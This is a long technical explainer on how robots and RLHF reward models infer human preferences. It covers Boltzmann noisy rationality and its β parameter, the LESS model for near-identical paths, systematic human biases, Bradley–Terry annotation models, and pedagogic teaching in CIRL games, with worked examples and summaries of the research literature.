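If her real β is 1, most of her actions will favour the wrong goal in about one in eight runs of five actions. The first robot is then wrong but easy to correct, while the second is almost certain of the wrong goal. A three-to-two split is strong evidence against the second robot's assumption, since someone with β = 5 would produce one only about once in 2,300 runs. But if the robot takes β as given, it only compares the goals with each other and doesn't check whether both explain her actions badly. It can detect the problem only if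 it estimates β along with θ.

No single value of β is right for every problem, because the formula contains only the product of β and the action's value. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. Many designers still leave β out, which sets it to 1, or use one constant for every kind of feedback.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much a wrong β harms reward inference. They used simulated grids with coloured cells, where θ set the reward for each colour. Before inferring an unknown reward, their robot received five answers from a simulated person under each of four reward functions it knew, and picked the β that made those answers most probable. It then inferred the unknown reward about as well as a robot that knew the true β. A robot that assumed β = 1 did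 much worse when the person was noisier than β = 1 implies, but only slightly worse when she was less noisy.

They recommend erring towards a β that is too low, and one of their proofs supports this. If the human makes a mistake that lowers her reward by Δ, the model gives her action a probability of at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ under the true reward function. With β = 5, a mistake that lowers her reward by one unit has a probability of at most 0.7% under the true reward function, so the robot looks for another reward function that explains the action better.

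Another of their propositions is too strong. It states that if the human never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among those that make her choice most probable, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which depends on the reward. The proposition holds in the two-goal example, where both goals have the same denominator, but fails in the office-supplies game. A perfectly rational person with θ = 0.45 makes two staples every time. A robot that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 37% if θ = 0.45 and 67% if θ = 0, so her consistency pushes its estimate towards 0. The error makes little difference in this case, since ninety staples are worth 49.5 to her and fifty of each are worth 50. Underestimating β is usually the safer mistake, as their simulations suggest, but it can bias the robot's estimate even when the human is perfectly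 rational.

A robot can also assume so much noise in the human's choices that it learns nothing from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in an experiment in their 2016 paper. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and then the robot starts from a random cell and acts alone. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to certain points, and θ lists the weights of those points. The robot infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which treats the whole path as a Boltzmann choice, with a parameter λ serving as β. Regret, which is how much more reward the robot would have earned if it had known θ, was lowest at an intermediate λ.

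The explanation depends on this human being a teacher. She works out what path features the robot would expect from someone with her θ, then looks for a path that matches them without giving up too much reward. If λ is close to zero, the robot expects everyone to wander aimlessly, so every θ leads to the same expected features and she can't signal hers. If λ is very large, the robot expects everyone to take a best path. Many values of θ share a best path, so their expected features are again the same. In between, people with different preferences should produce different paths, and she can aim for the one that identifies her. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher can communicate more to a robot that expects some noise, even if her own behavior isn't noisy, but it isn't evidence that people are noisy.

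### Different kinds of feedback

A person can also teach a robot by comparing two of its paths or by stopping it partway. The Boltzmann formula covers these cases if the designer changes the list of options the person chooses from: all possible actions for a demonstration, two paths for a comparison, and every possible stopping time for an emergency stop. But the same person may be good at one kind of teaching and clumsy at another. For example, it is easier to say which of two motions looks better than to steer a robot arm with seven joints.

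Ghosal and colleagues found that β affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Demonstrations are the most informative when β is high, because the person picks from every possible path, but comparisons are more informative when β is low, even if she is equally noisy in both. A noisy person with thousands of options will probably pick one that reveals little about θ, whereas the robot can choose the two options in a comparison so that either answer is useful. Ghosal and colleagues also simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three underrated her comparisons and asked for the wrong kinds of feedback.

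They then had seven people give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using controls for the demonstrations that were hard to handle. With a β fitted to a person's data on the other four reward functions, the robot learned more from demonstrations than with β = 1, and no less from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose what to ask. These results come from very few people and from demonstrations that were made hard on purpose. The calibration also relies on assigning people a reward function, which is possible in a laboratory but awkward in a home.

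### Paths that are nearly the same

The Boltzmann model treats every option as distinct, which is a problem when some are nearly identical. If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model predicts that a person goes left half the time. If there are two more equally good routes on the right, differing from the first by only a step or two, the prediction for the left drops to a quarter, even though the left route is as good as before.

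Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, ran this test with people online. They recruited 80 participants, excluded three who failed an attention check, and showed each of the others one of two grids. Where there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. From this figure, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% will go left when there are three routes on the right. In fact, 41% of the 37 people who saw that grid did. The researchers' own model, LESS, predicted 47.5%. It divides the weight of each path by the density of similar paths around it:

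$$p(\text{path}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\text{reward of the path})}{\text{density of similar paths}}.$$

The data rule out the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) and are compatible with LESS, but with 37 participants they are also compatible with many rules between the two. Participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

Near-copies distort what the robot infers as well as what it predicts. Suppose the robot is trying to infer whether a person likes both sides equally or values the left by one unit more, and it assumes β = 1. With one route on each side, the probability of going left is 0.50 under the first hypothesis and 0.73 under the second, so seeing her go left raises the odds that she prefers the left by a factor of 1.46. With three routes on the right, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.48, and the factor is 1.90. If she thinks of the three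 routes as one option, the robot infers too much from her choice because it counts them separately. If she instead picks one of many similar paths, the robot infers too little.

Robots that move continuously can't avoid this, because between any two paths there are always more. In practice the designer samples some paths to stand in for all of them, and the sample determines which regions are crowded. Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example away from a laptop, and repeated the inference with ten different samples of paths. For the laptop task, the conclusions from a single demonstration varied less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, they varied equally little under both models. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more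 consistent. These people's true θ is unknown, so the arm experiment measures only whether the robot's inferences agree with one another. The evidence on accuracy comes from simulation, where each model did better on data it had generated itself.

### Mistakes with a direction

A noisy human makes mistakes, but for every β above zero, her best action is still the one she takes most often. People also make the same mistake over and over, and no value of β can represent that.

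Suppose a commuter cares only about getting home early and wrongly believes that the train is faster than the bus. Her robot knows the timetable and considers two hypotheses. Either she wants to save time, and the bus is worth one unit more to her, or she likes trains, and the train is worth one unit more. She takes the train every day. With β = 1, after ten days the robot's odds that she likes trains are about 22,000 to 1. A more cautious designer might set β to 0.1, but then the robot reaches the same odds after a hundred days. Assuming more noise only delays the wrong conclusion, unless β = 0, in which case the robot learns nothing from her choices.

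To represent her, a model has to separate what she wants from what she believes. *Human irrationality* does this by changing one part of the calculation that produces an action's value and leaving the rest alone. For an optimist, it replaces the true probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ with

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\omega\,(r + \gamma V(s'))},$$

where $r + \gamma V(s')$ is how good that outcome would be for her. With ω above zero, she overrates the chance of good outcomes, and with ω below zero, she is a pessimist. Other changes produce people who overestimate their control over random events, feel losses more than gains, or plan only a few steps ahead.

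If the robot knows about the bias, it can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* tested this on 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, and 64 possible values of θ. It scored the robot by the probability that it gave to the true θ after 3, 15 or 30 of the simulated person's actions. Given enough data, every bias except the exaggerated fear of losses had some strength at which the robot did better than with a rational person. The paper picked the best strength after seeing the results, so this shows that a bias can help the robot learn, not that it usually does.

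Their driving task shows how a bias can help. A simulated driver has to merge between two cars, and θ, which has four possible values, includes how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever her θ is, so the robot's probability for the true value stays at about 1/4. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed and swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. She drives worse, but her behaviour depends more on θ, so it splits the four values into two groups and raises the probability of the true one to about 1/2.

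If the robot doesn't know about the bias and assumes a Boltzmann human, its inference can be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias often avoided this, even when it was wrong about the bias's strength. A robot also did better than one that assumed a Boltzmann human when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, assuming a low discount factor for someone who looks a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

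That comparison used a Boltzmann robot with β fixed at 10, a very confident setting. In their own grids, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a robot with a fitted β learns more from biased people than a robot with β = 1. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people, though a robot that knew their bias often did much better still. It didn't help with optimists. Yet on the random decision problems of *Human irrationality*, strong optimism was the most informative bias for a robot that knew about it. So whether an optimist's behaviour is useful or misleading evidence depends almost entirely on the robot's model.

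A good fit doesn't guarantee that the robot will infer the right reward either. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, some extremely short-sighted people behaved almost exactly like Boltzmann humans, but the robot still failed to infer their reward because Boltzmann humans with quite different rewards would have behaved the same way.

Time inconsistency is harder for the noisy model than short-sightedness. Suppose a person values a reward of size $r$ that is $d$ days away at $r/(1+d)$. On day zero, she prefers 15 on day twelve, which is worth 1.15 to her, to 10 on day ten, which is worth 0.91. When day ten comes, the 10 is worth 10 to her and the 15 only 5, so she takes the 10. In a CIRL game θ never changes, so a Boltzmann robot counts her plan as evidence for one θ and her action as evidence for another. If the two are equally strong evidence, it concludes that she is indifferent, although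 she had a clear preference both times. The hyperbolic discounting in *Human irrationality* doesn't capture this. Its recursive formula gives the near future extra weight, but two delayed rewards keep the same order as they approach if nothing else happens in the meantime. Even a better formula wouldn't settle whether the robot should help her stick to her plan or get what she wants on the day.

The most basic assumption these models share is that there is a θ for the human to know. If she has never thought about a question, or her answer depends on the wording, there is no fixed value for her noisy answers to vary around. A robot that asks "Are you sure?" and hears "yes" becomes more confident, even though she may only have repeated her first guess.

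### Choosing between two chatbot answers

The noisy model is also at work in most chatbots. In RLHF, an annotator typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It is the Boltzmann model with two options. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the Boltzmann probability of choosing A is

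$$\frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) writes in both forms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model that economists fit to consumer choices. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, so developers assume a Boltzmann human and infer θ, whether or not they think of it that way.

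The formula implies that odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 16 to 1. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences only if each answer can be given a positive score so that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two scores. If no such scores exist, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

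This average makes the result depend on who compared which answers. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, training gives the answers equal scores. If nobody happens to compare C with A, the model fits the other two comparisons perfectly and predicts that people prefer A to C by 4 to 1, when they prefer C by 2 to 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles and disagreement between annotators among the ways human preferences violate the model. If half the annotators love A and half love B, the model rates the two answers as equally good.

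The model also needs the right quantity in the exponent. When people compare clips of a robot at work, researchers usually assume they add up the reward in each clip. People may instead judge the decisions by the clip's regret, which is the reward lost through moves that weren't the best available. Take a vehicle that loses 1 for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 at the goal. Three moves straight towards the goal earn −3, and three moves away from it that pick up a coin earn −2. The summed-reward model gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the detour. But the detour adds six moves for one coin, a regret of 5, so the regret model gives odds of 148 to 1 against it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Knox and others in which regret fitted people's choices better than summed reward did.

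In their own experiments, they tried to change how people choose instead of changing the model. When they displayed the summed rewards or the regrets next to the clips, or trained participants to use one of the two rules, participants' choices came close to the intended rule. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, where participants who had learned one of the two rules no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired. For chatbots, the choice between the rules currently matters little, because annotators mostly judge single answers, for which the two rules mostly agree. It would matter if annotators judged long conversations.

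In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine whether annotators have stable preferences to report. They searched two public data sets of ratings from 0 to 100 for nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 19.9% of 683 pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the share was 35.7% of 673 pairs. That figure is inflated because more than half of those pairs contained requests that actually differed in harm. Among the equivalent pairs, 29.2% had ratings more than 15 points apart.

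Inconsistency of this kind doesn't necessarily change which answer a Bradley–Terry model ranks higher. If 90% of annotators with a real preference favour A, and half of all annotators choose at random, A wins 70% of the time. The estimated gap between the rewards shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A's is still higher. Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous, and Ghafouri and colleagues report such errors. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A ceiling effect may account for part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also ratings, not choices between two answers, so they are evidence about whether annotators have a stable θ but don't test the shape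 of the Bradley–Terry curve.

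## How does the pedagogic model work?

Suppose a robot expects the human to act like an expert working alone and responds to that as well as it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office-supplies game to prove that, in some games, the human's best response to this robot is to depart from expert behaviour.

### The price of a clear signal

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects this sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, acts on the mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

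Now let θ be 0.49, so that a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples, like an expert | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gets 4.10 more from the robot's work. The robot now believes that θ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but 50 of each is also the best output for the true value, 0.49.

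The same arithmetic shows what she should do for any θ. If she makes two staples, the pair ends up with 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$. If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. One of each is therefore better if

$$92(1-\theta) < 51, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446,$$

and, by symmetry, as long as θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554.

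A robot that knows she follows this rule takes one of each to mean that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and two staples to mean that θ is below 0.446. The mean values of θ in these ranges are 0.5 and about 0.22, so the robot makes the same things as before. Neither player can therefore gain by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair of policies as the optimal equilibrium of the game.

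The human doesn't always signal when doing so would improve the robot's choice. At θ = 0.445, 50 of each item is worth 0.05 more than 90 staples, but to get the robot to make 50 of each, she would have to make one of each herself, which is worth 0.11 less than making two staples. She therefore makes two staples, and the robot makes 90.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this game teaching doesn't help much on average. If every θ is equally likely, an expert and her robot earn 69 on average, and a teacher and her robot earn about 69.27. Teaching changes what the human does only when θ is close to 0.5, where the robot would otherwise choose the wrong output.

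Larger problems have too many possible demonstrations to compare by hand. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for choosing a demonstration path τ:

$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau'} \;\; \phi(\tau')^\top\theta \;-\; \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau')\|^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau')$ adds up the features along a path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect from someone with her θ. The first term is the reward she earns on the way, and the second is a penalty, weighted by η, for giving the robot the wrong impression. On a grid with two good areas, an expert walks to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. A teacher who follows the rule visits both. In simulations with 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better with the teacher than with the expert, whether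 the reward had three features or ten. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real teacher would have to guess.

### From literal human to pedagogic robot

The office-supplies example started with an expert, derived a robot that expects her, and then derived a human who takes that robot into account. The pedagogic model makes this a general recipe, which Milli and Dragan write as

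$$R_k = \text{best response to } H_k, \qquad H_{k+1} = \text{improving response to } R_k.$$

$H_0$ is the literal human, and $R_0$ is the literal robot, which interprets the actions of $H_0$ correctly. $H_1$ is the pedagogic human, who chooses actions for their effect on $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the pedagogic robot, which interprets the actions of $H_1$ correctly. The recursion can continue indefinitely.

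The definition sets a weaker requirement for the human than for the robot. An improving response only has to do at least as well with $R_k$ as her previous policy did, so the teacher can make mistakes. Even so, the team's payoff never falls when the human and the robot both move up a level, because her new policy does at least as well with the old robot as her previous policy did, and the new robot does at least as well with her new policy as the old robot did.

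*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016, was among the first papers to build such a teacher for reward functions. It starts with an example about numbers. To teach the concept "even numbers", a teacher could show the set {2, 2, 2} or the set {2, 18, 202}. If she drew even numbers at random, both sets would be equally likely. But a learner who sees the first will probably think the concept is "the number 2", so a good example has to fit the right answer and also rule out the wrong ones.

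Their teacher therefore chooses a path $j$ according to what a literal observer would conclude from it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

$P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid j)$ is the observer's posterior probability of the true θ after seeing path j, and α measures how strongly the human favours informative paths. At α = 0 she picks a path at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the most informative one.

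In the choice between grass and pavement, the literal robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine. It raises that probability to 1 if it sees her on the grass and lowers it to 1/3 if it sees her on the pavement. When the grass is fine, a teacher with α = 1 chooses each route in proportion to these probabilities, so she takes the pavement 1/4 of the time. Repeating the two steps gives 1/5 for the next robot and 1/6 for the next teacher, and the denominator keeps rising by one with each step.

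| Level | Chance that she takes the pavement when the grass is fine | Robot's probability that the grass is fine after it sees her on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 (pedagogic) | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |

At every level, someone who has to avoid the grass takes the pavement with certainty. The numbers approach zero, where each route has exactly one meaning, but each round helps less than the one before. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, note that models of this type usually get their predictive power from the first few levels. Designers mostly stop at the pedagogic robot. (The pedagogic human described earlier, who never takes the pavement when the grass is fine, is the limit of very large α.)

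The recursion needs a literal level to start from, and actions have no dictionary meanings to provide one. *Communication in Action* compares actions to language. If a friend says he ate some of the pizza, his words are literally true even if he ate all of it. The listener infers that some is left because the friend would otherwise have said "all". For actions, the literal level is what a person would do if nobody were watching, and the teacher builds on that.

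The recursion can only strengthen an existing difference in literal behaviour, so it fails when a literal human acts the same way whatever she wants. In the earlier example of the red and blue buttons, she presses each half the time, whichever drink she wants. A literal robot then learns nothing from either button, so a teacher has no reason to prefer one button to the other, and the next robot learns nothing either.

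### How much she will pay to teach

The teacher in *Showing versus Doing* cares only about the observer's conclusion. The task's rewards affect her choice through the observer's model of a literal human, but she doesn't count the reward she loses by taking a path. To keep her from choosing absurd paths, the model has to limit path length and exclude paths that a literal human would almost never take.

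Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced this with a teacher who weighs the task against the lesson. At each step she receives a modified reward:

$$r_{\text{teach}} = r_{\text{task}} + \kappa\,\big[b_{\text{after}}(\theta) - b_{\text{before}}(\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary reward for the task. In the brackets, $b_{\text{before}}(\theta)$ is the literal robot's probability for the true θ before her action, and $b_{\text{after}}(\theta)$ is its probability afterwards. The weight κ is the amount of task reward she would give up to raise that probability from 0 to 1. When κ = 0, she is a literal human again.

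The grass illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the grass is fine to walk on but wet, which costs her an amount $m$ that the robot doesn't know about. Crossing it would raise the literal robot's belief from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Taking the pavement would lower the belief to 1/3, a loss of 1/6. The two routes therefore differ by 2/3 in belief, and she crosses the grass if

$$m < \tfrac{2}{3}\kappa.$$

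With κ = 0.3, she is willing to get her feet wet at any cost up to 0.2.

If she doesn't discount the future, the belief terms along a whole path add up to κ times the difference between the robot's final and initial belief, so she can't gain extra reward by confusing the robot and then correcting it. She may well repeat herself, though, because a literal robot that allows for noise isn't certain after one step on a coloured tile. Each time she steps back onto the tile, she gives the robot more evidence that it is safe. She stops when the next increase in belief is worth less than the time it takes.

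To plan such a demonstration, she has to track the robot's belief as well as her own position. She may act differently the second time she visits a square, when the robot already knows part of the lesson. Ho and colleagues treat her position and the observer's belief as the state of a decision problem, which they solve approximately by allowing only a limited set of beliefs. They get her action probabilities by applying the Boltzmann formula to the values computed with the modified reward. Milli and Dragan use the same model for their pedagogic human.

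The pedagogic robot then uses these action probabilities as its likelihood. It has to track both its own belief and that of the literal robot it assumes the human is teaching. Ho and colleagues give the example of a parent who teaches a child to tie her shoes and folds the laces to look like bunny ears. A naive observer can explain the ears only as part of tying a shoe, but a sophisticated one can also explain them as the parent's way of making the step clear.

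Unlike the human in a CIRL game, this teacher wants the robot to have the right belief even when it doesn't change what the robot should do. In the office-supplies game, the robot should make 90 staples whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2. A teacher with a large κ would give up reward to help the robot tell the two values apart, but a CIRL human wouldn't, because she cares about the robot's belief only as far as it improves the robot's actions.

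### Solving the game for both players

Another gap in the κ model is that the pedagogic human teaches as if the robot were literal, but the robot may be pedagogic. If she takes that into account, the robot has to take her reasoning into account, and so on without end.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a point where this regress stops. They want a human policy and a way of interpreting it that are consistent with each other. In their version of the game, she sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing her own, and she does so noisily:

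$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big),$$

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

The first line is the Boltzmann model, except that the value $Q$ now depends on the robot's belief $b$ and accounts for everything the robot will do later as a result of the human's action. The second line is Bayes' rule with that policy as the likelihood. The two lines depend on each other because the value of her action depends on what the robot will conclude from it, and its conclusion depends on how she values her actions.

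Fisac and colleagues solve the equations backwards in time. At the last step, the value of an action is just its reward. One step earlier, the value of ending up with each belief is already known, so the algorithm looks for action probabilities and belief updates that are consistent with each other. It then repeats this for each earlier step. The human in this model teaches only because a better-informed robot earns her more reward, so κ is unnecessary.

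The method was tested in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her literally keeps making salad. The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's interpretation.

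There were four possible recipes, and the robot started with no information about which one she wanted. Its chance of cooking the right meal was as follows.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acts as an expert, robot interprets her literally | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Human teaches, robot expects it | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

In both rows, the simulated human behaves exactly as the robot assumes, so the table only shows how much teaching helps when the human model is right. Even then, teaching helps little at β = 1, because a very noisy person can't send a clear signal.

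Even a small kitchen problem was slow to solve exactly, because the coordinator in the original one-player version of CIRL has to choose among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ tables of human actions and combine each with every robot action.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that nearly all of these tables are unnecessary. Because the human knows θ and can see the state of the world, the algorithm can fix a plan for how the robot will respond to each of her actions, then work out her best action for each θ separately and ignore every other table. With three human actions and ten values of θ, it compares 30 combinations of action and θ for each plan and world state instead of searching 59,049 tables.

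A Bellman update is the step by which such algorithms compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The modified update is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

Here $s$ is a world state and a value of θ. The robot's plan σ consists of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action she might take in response. The number $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the total reward the pair can expect from that plan. The sum is the value of one of her actions, and the maximum is the value of her best one. Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy. The update also cuts the time and memory needed for each step by a factor on the order of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

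The formula also makes it easy to replace the rational human. If she doesn't always take the best action, the algorithm can average over her actions instead of taking the maximum:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid Q)\; \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The same algorithm can solve the game for any human model in which the human's action probabilities depend on the values of her actions, and those values include the robot's later responses. The Boltzmann model is one example, so a designer can solve the game for a noisy teacher without building a new algorithm.

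In a cooking game with two ingredients, Malik and colleagues measured how long it took to find the robot's optimal policy.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. Adding ingredients made the problem harder because it gave both players more actions and enlarged the state space. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard one didn't finish in two hours. For larger kitchens, the researchers used the same idea in an approximate algorithm that samples possible futures. It solved games with six or seven ingredients that two competing methods couldn't solve with the same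 number of samples, and one game it solved had about ten billion states. Planning under uncertainty is still hard in general, and the modified update removes only the difficulty that came from the tables.

One of their solutions contains an unusual signal. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, which takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A literal human who wants soup starts with each of the three ingredients with probability 1/3, and one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread with probability 1/2 each. If a literal robot thinks the two dishes are equally likely and then sees her prepare bread, it gives the sandwich only a 60% chance.

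In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting contributes nothing to the meal, and someone cooking alone wouldn't do it. But when she waits, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup.

Malik and colleagues say the person waits because adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. This is true with a literal robot, but once both players know that a person who wants soup will choose tomatoes, choosing bread would signal a sandwich just as clearly. Waiting looks like one of several equally good codes, and a person who has never seen the solution might not choose the same one.

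With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, whereas an expert paired with a literal robot failed up to half the time. In another simulation, with four recipes, the researchers planned robots for rational and for noisy humans and tested each robot with both kinds of human. Averaged over these robots, a human who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. A human who acted as though alone got it about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisy. How noisy a teacher can be and still succeed depends on β, as the 29% in the earlier kitchen example shows. The simulations do not test whether people actually teach this way.

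### When one round of teaching is enough

In a few games, the robot doesn't need to solve the whole problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which one pass through the recursion, from literal human to pedagogic robot, gives an optimal pair of policies. They illustrate it with a small block-building game.

Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human and then the robot each add one block, either at the side or on top. Goal A needs two more blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

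| Her block, then the robot's | Reward if the goal is A | Reward if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

A rational literal human with goal A always plays the side move. With goal B both moves are equally good, so she plays each half the time. Suppose the robot's prior probability for A is $b$ and it sees the side move. A literal robot then computes

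$$P(A \mid \text{side}) = \frac{1 \cdot b}{1 \cdot b + \tfrac12 (1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$ this is 0.4/1.2, or one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational human, so assuming more rationality can't raise it. The side move is the best evidence for A that she can give, but it is also compatible with B. The pavement in the earlier example has the same problem, since she may take it whether or not the grass is fine.

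More generally, if A allows $k$ best actions and B allows those and perhaps others, $m$ in all, the ceiling is

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

If the two goals allow exactly the same actions, the robot learns nothing and keeps its prior.

The ceiling affects what the robot builds. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to A after her side move, a side block has an expected value of $2p$ and a top block $2(1-p)$, so it places its block at the side only if $p$ is above 1/2. When $b$ is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2 and the robot responds to her side move with a top block. If she plays the top move instead, the robot is certain that the goal is B and completes it with a side block. A human who wants A therefore gets B whichever move she makes, which matters for whether she can correct the robot.

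To remove the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add a human who anticipates the literal robot's response, and they assume that this response is noisy. Let the robot's rationality parameter be $\beta^R = 1$ and the prior 0.2. After a side move, the literal robot gives A a probability of 1/3, so it expects a reward of 4/3 from adding a top block and 2/3 from adding a side block. It prefers the top block, but because of the noise it still adds a side block about 34% of the time. After a top move, it is certain of B and mistakenly adds another top block only about 12% of the time. The human's moves therefore have the following average rewards.

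| Her move | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A rational teacher who wants A plays the side move. One who wants B now plays the top move every time, because the robot is less likely to spoil the structure afterwards. Her two best moves for B used to be tied, and that tie caused the ceiling. A pedagogic robot that expects this teacher sees a side move and is certain that the goal is A, whatever its prior was. It adds a side block, and the team earns 2.

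The noise in the imagined literal robot is essential. If that robot always took its best action, then with a prior of 0.2 it would build B after either move. A human who wanted B would earn 2 whichever move they made, and one who wanted A would earn 0, so neither would have a reason to prefer one move over the other.

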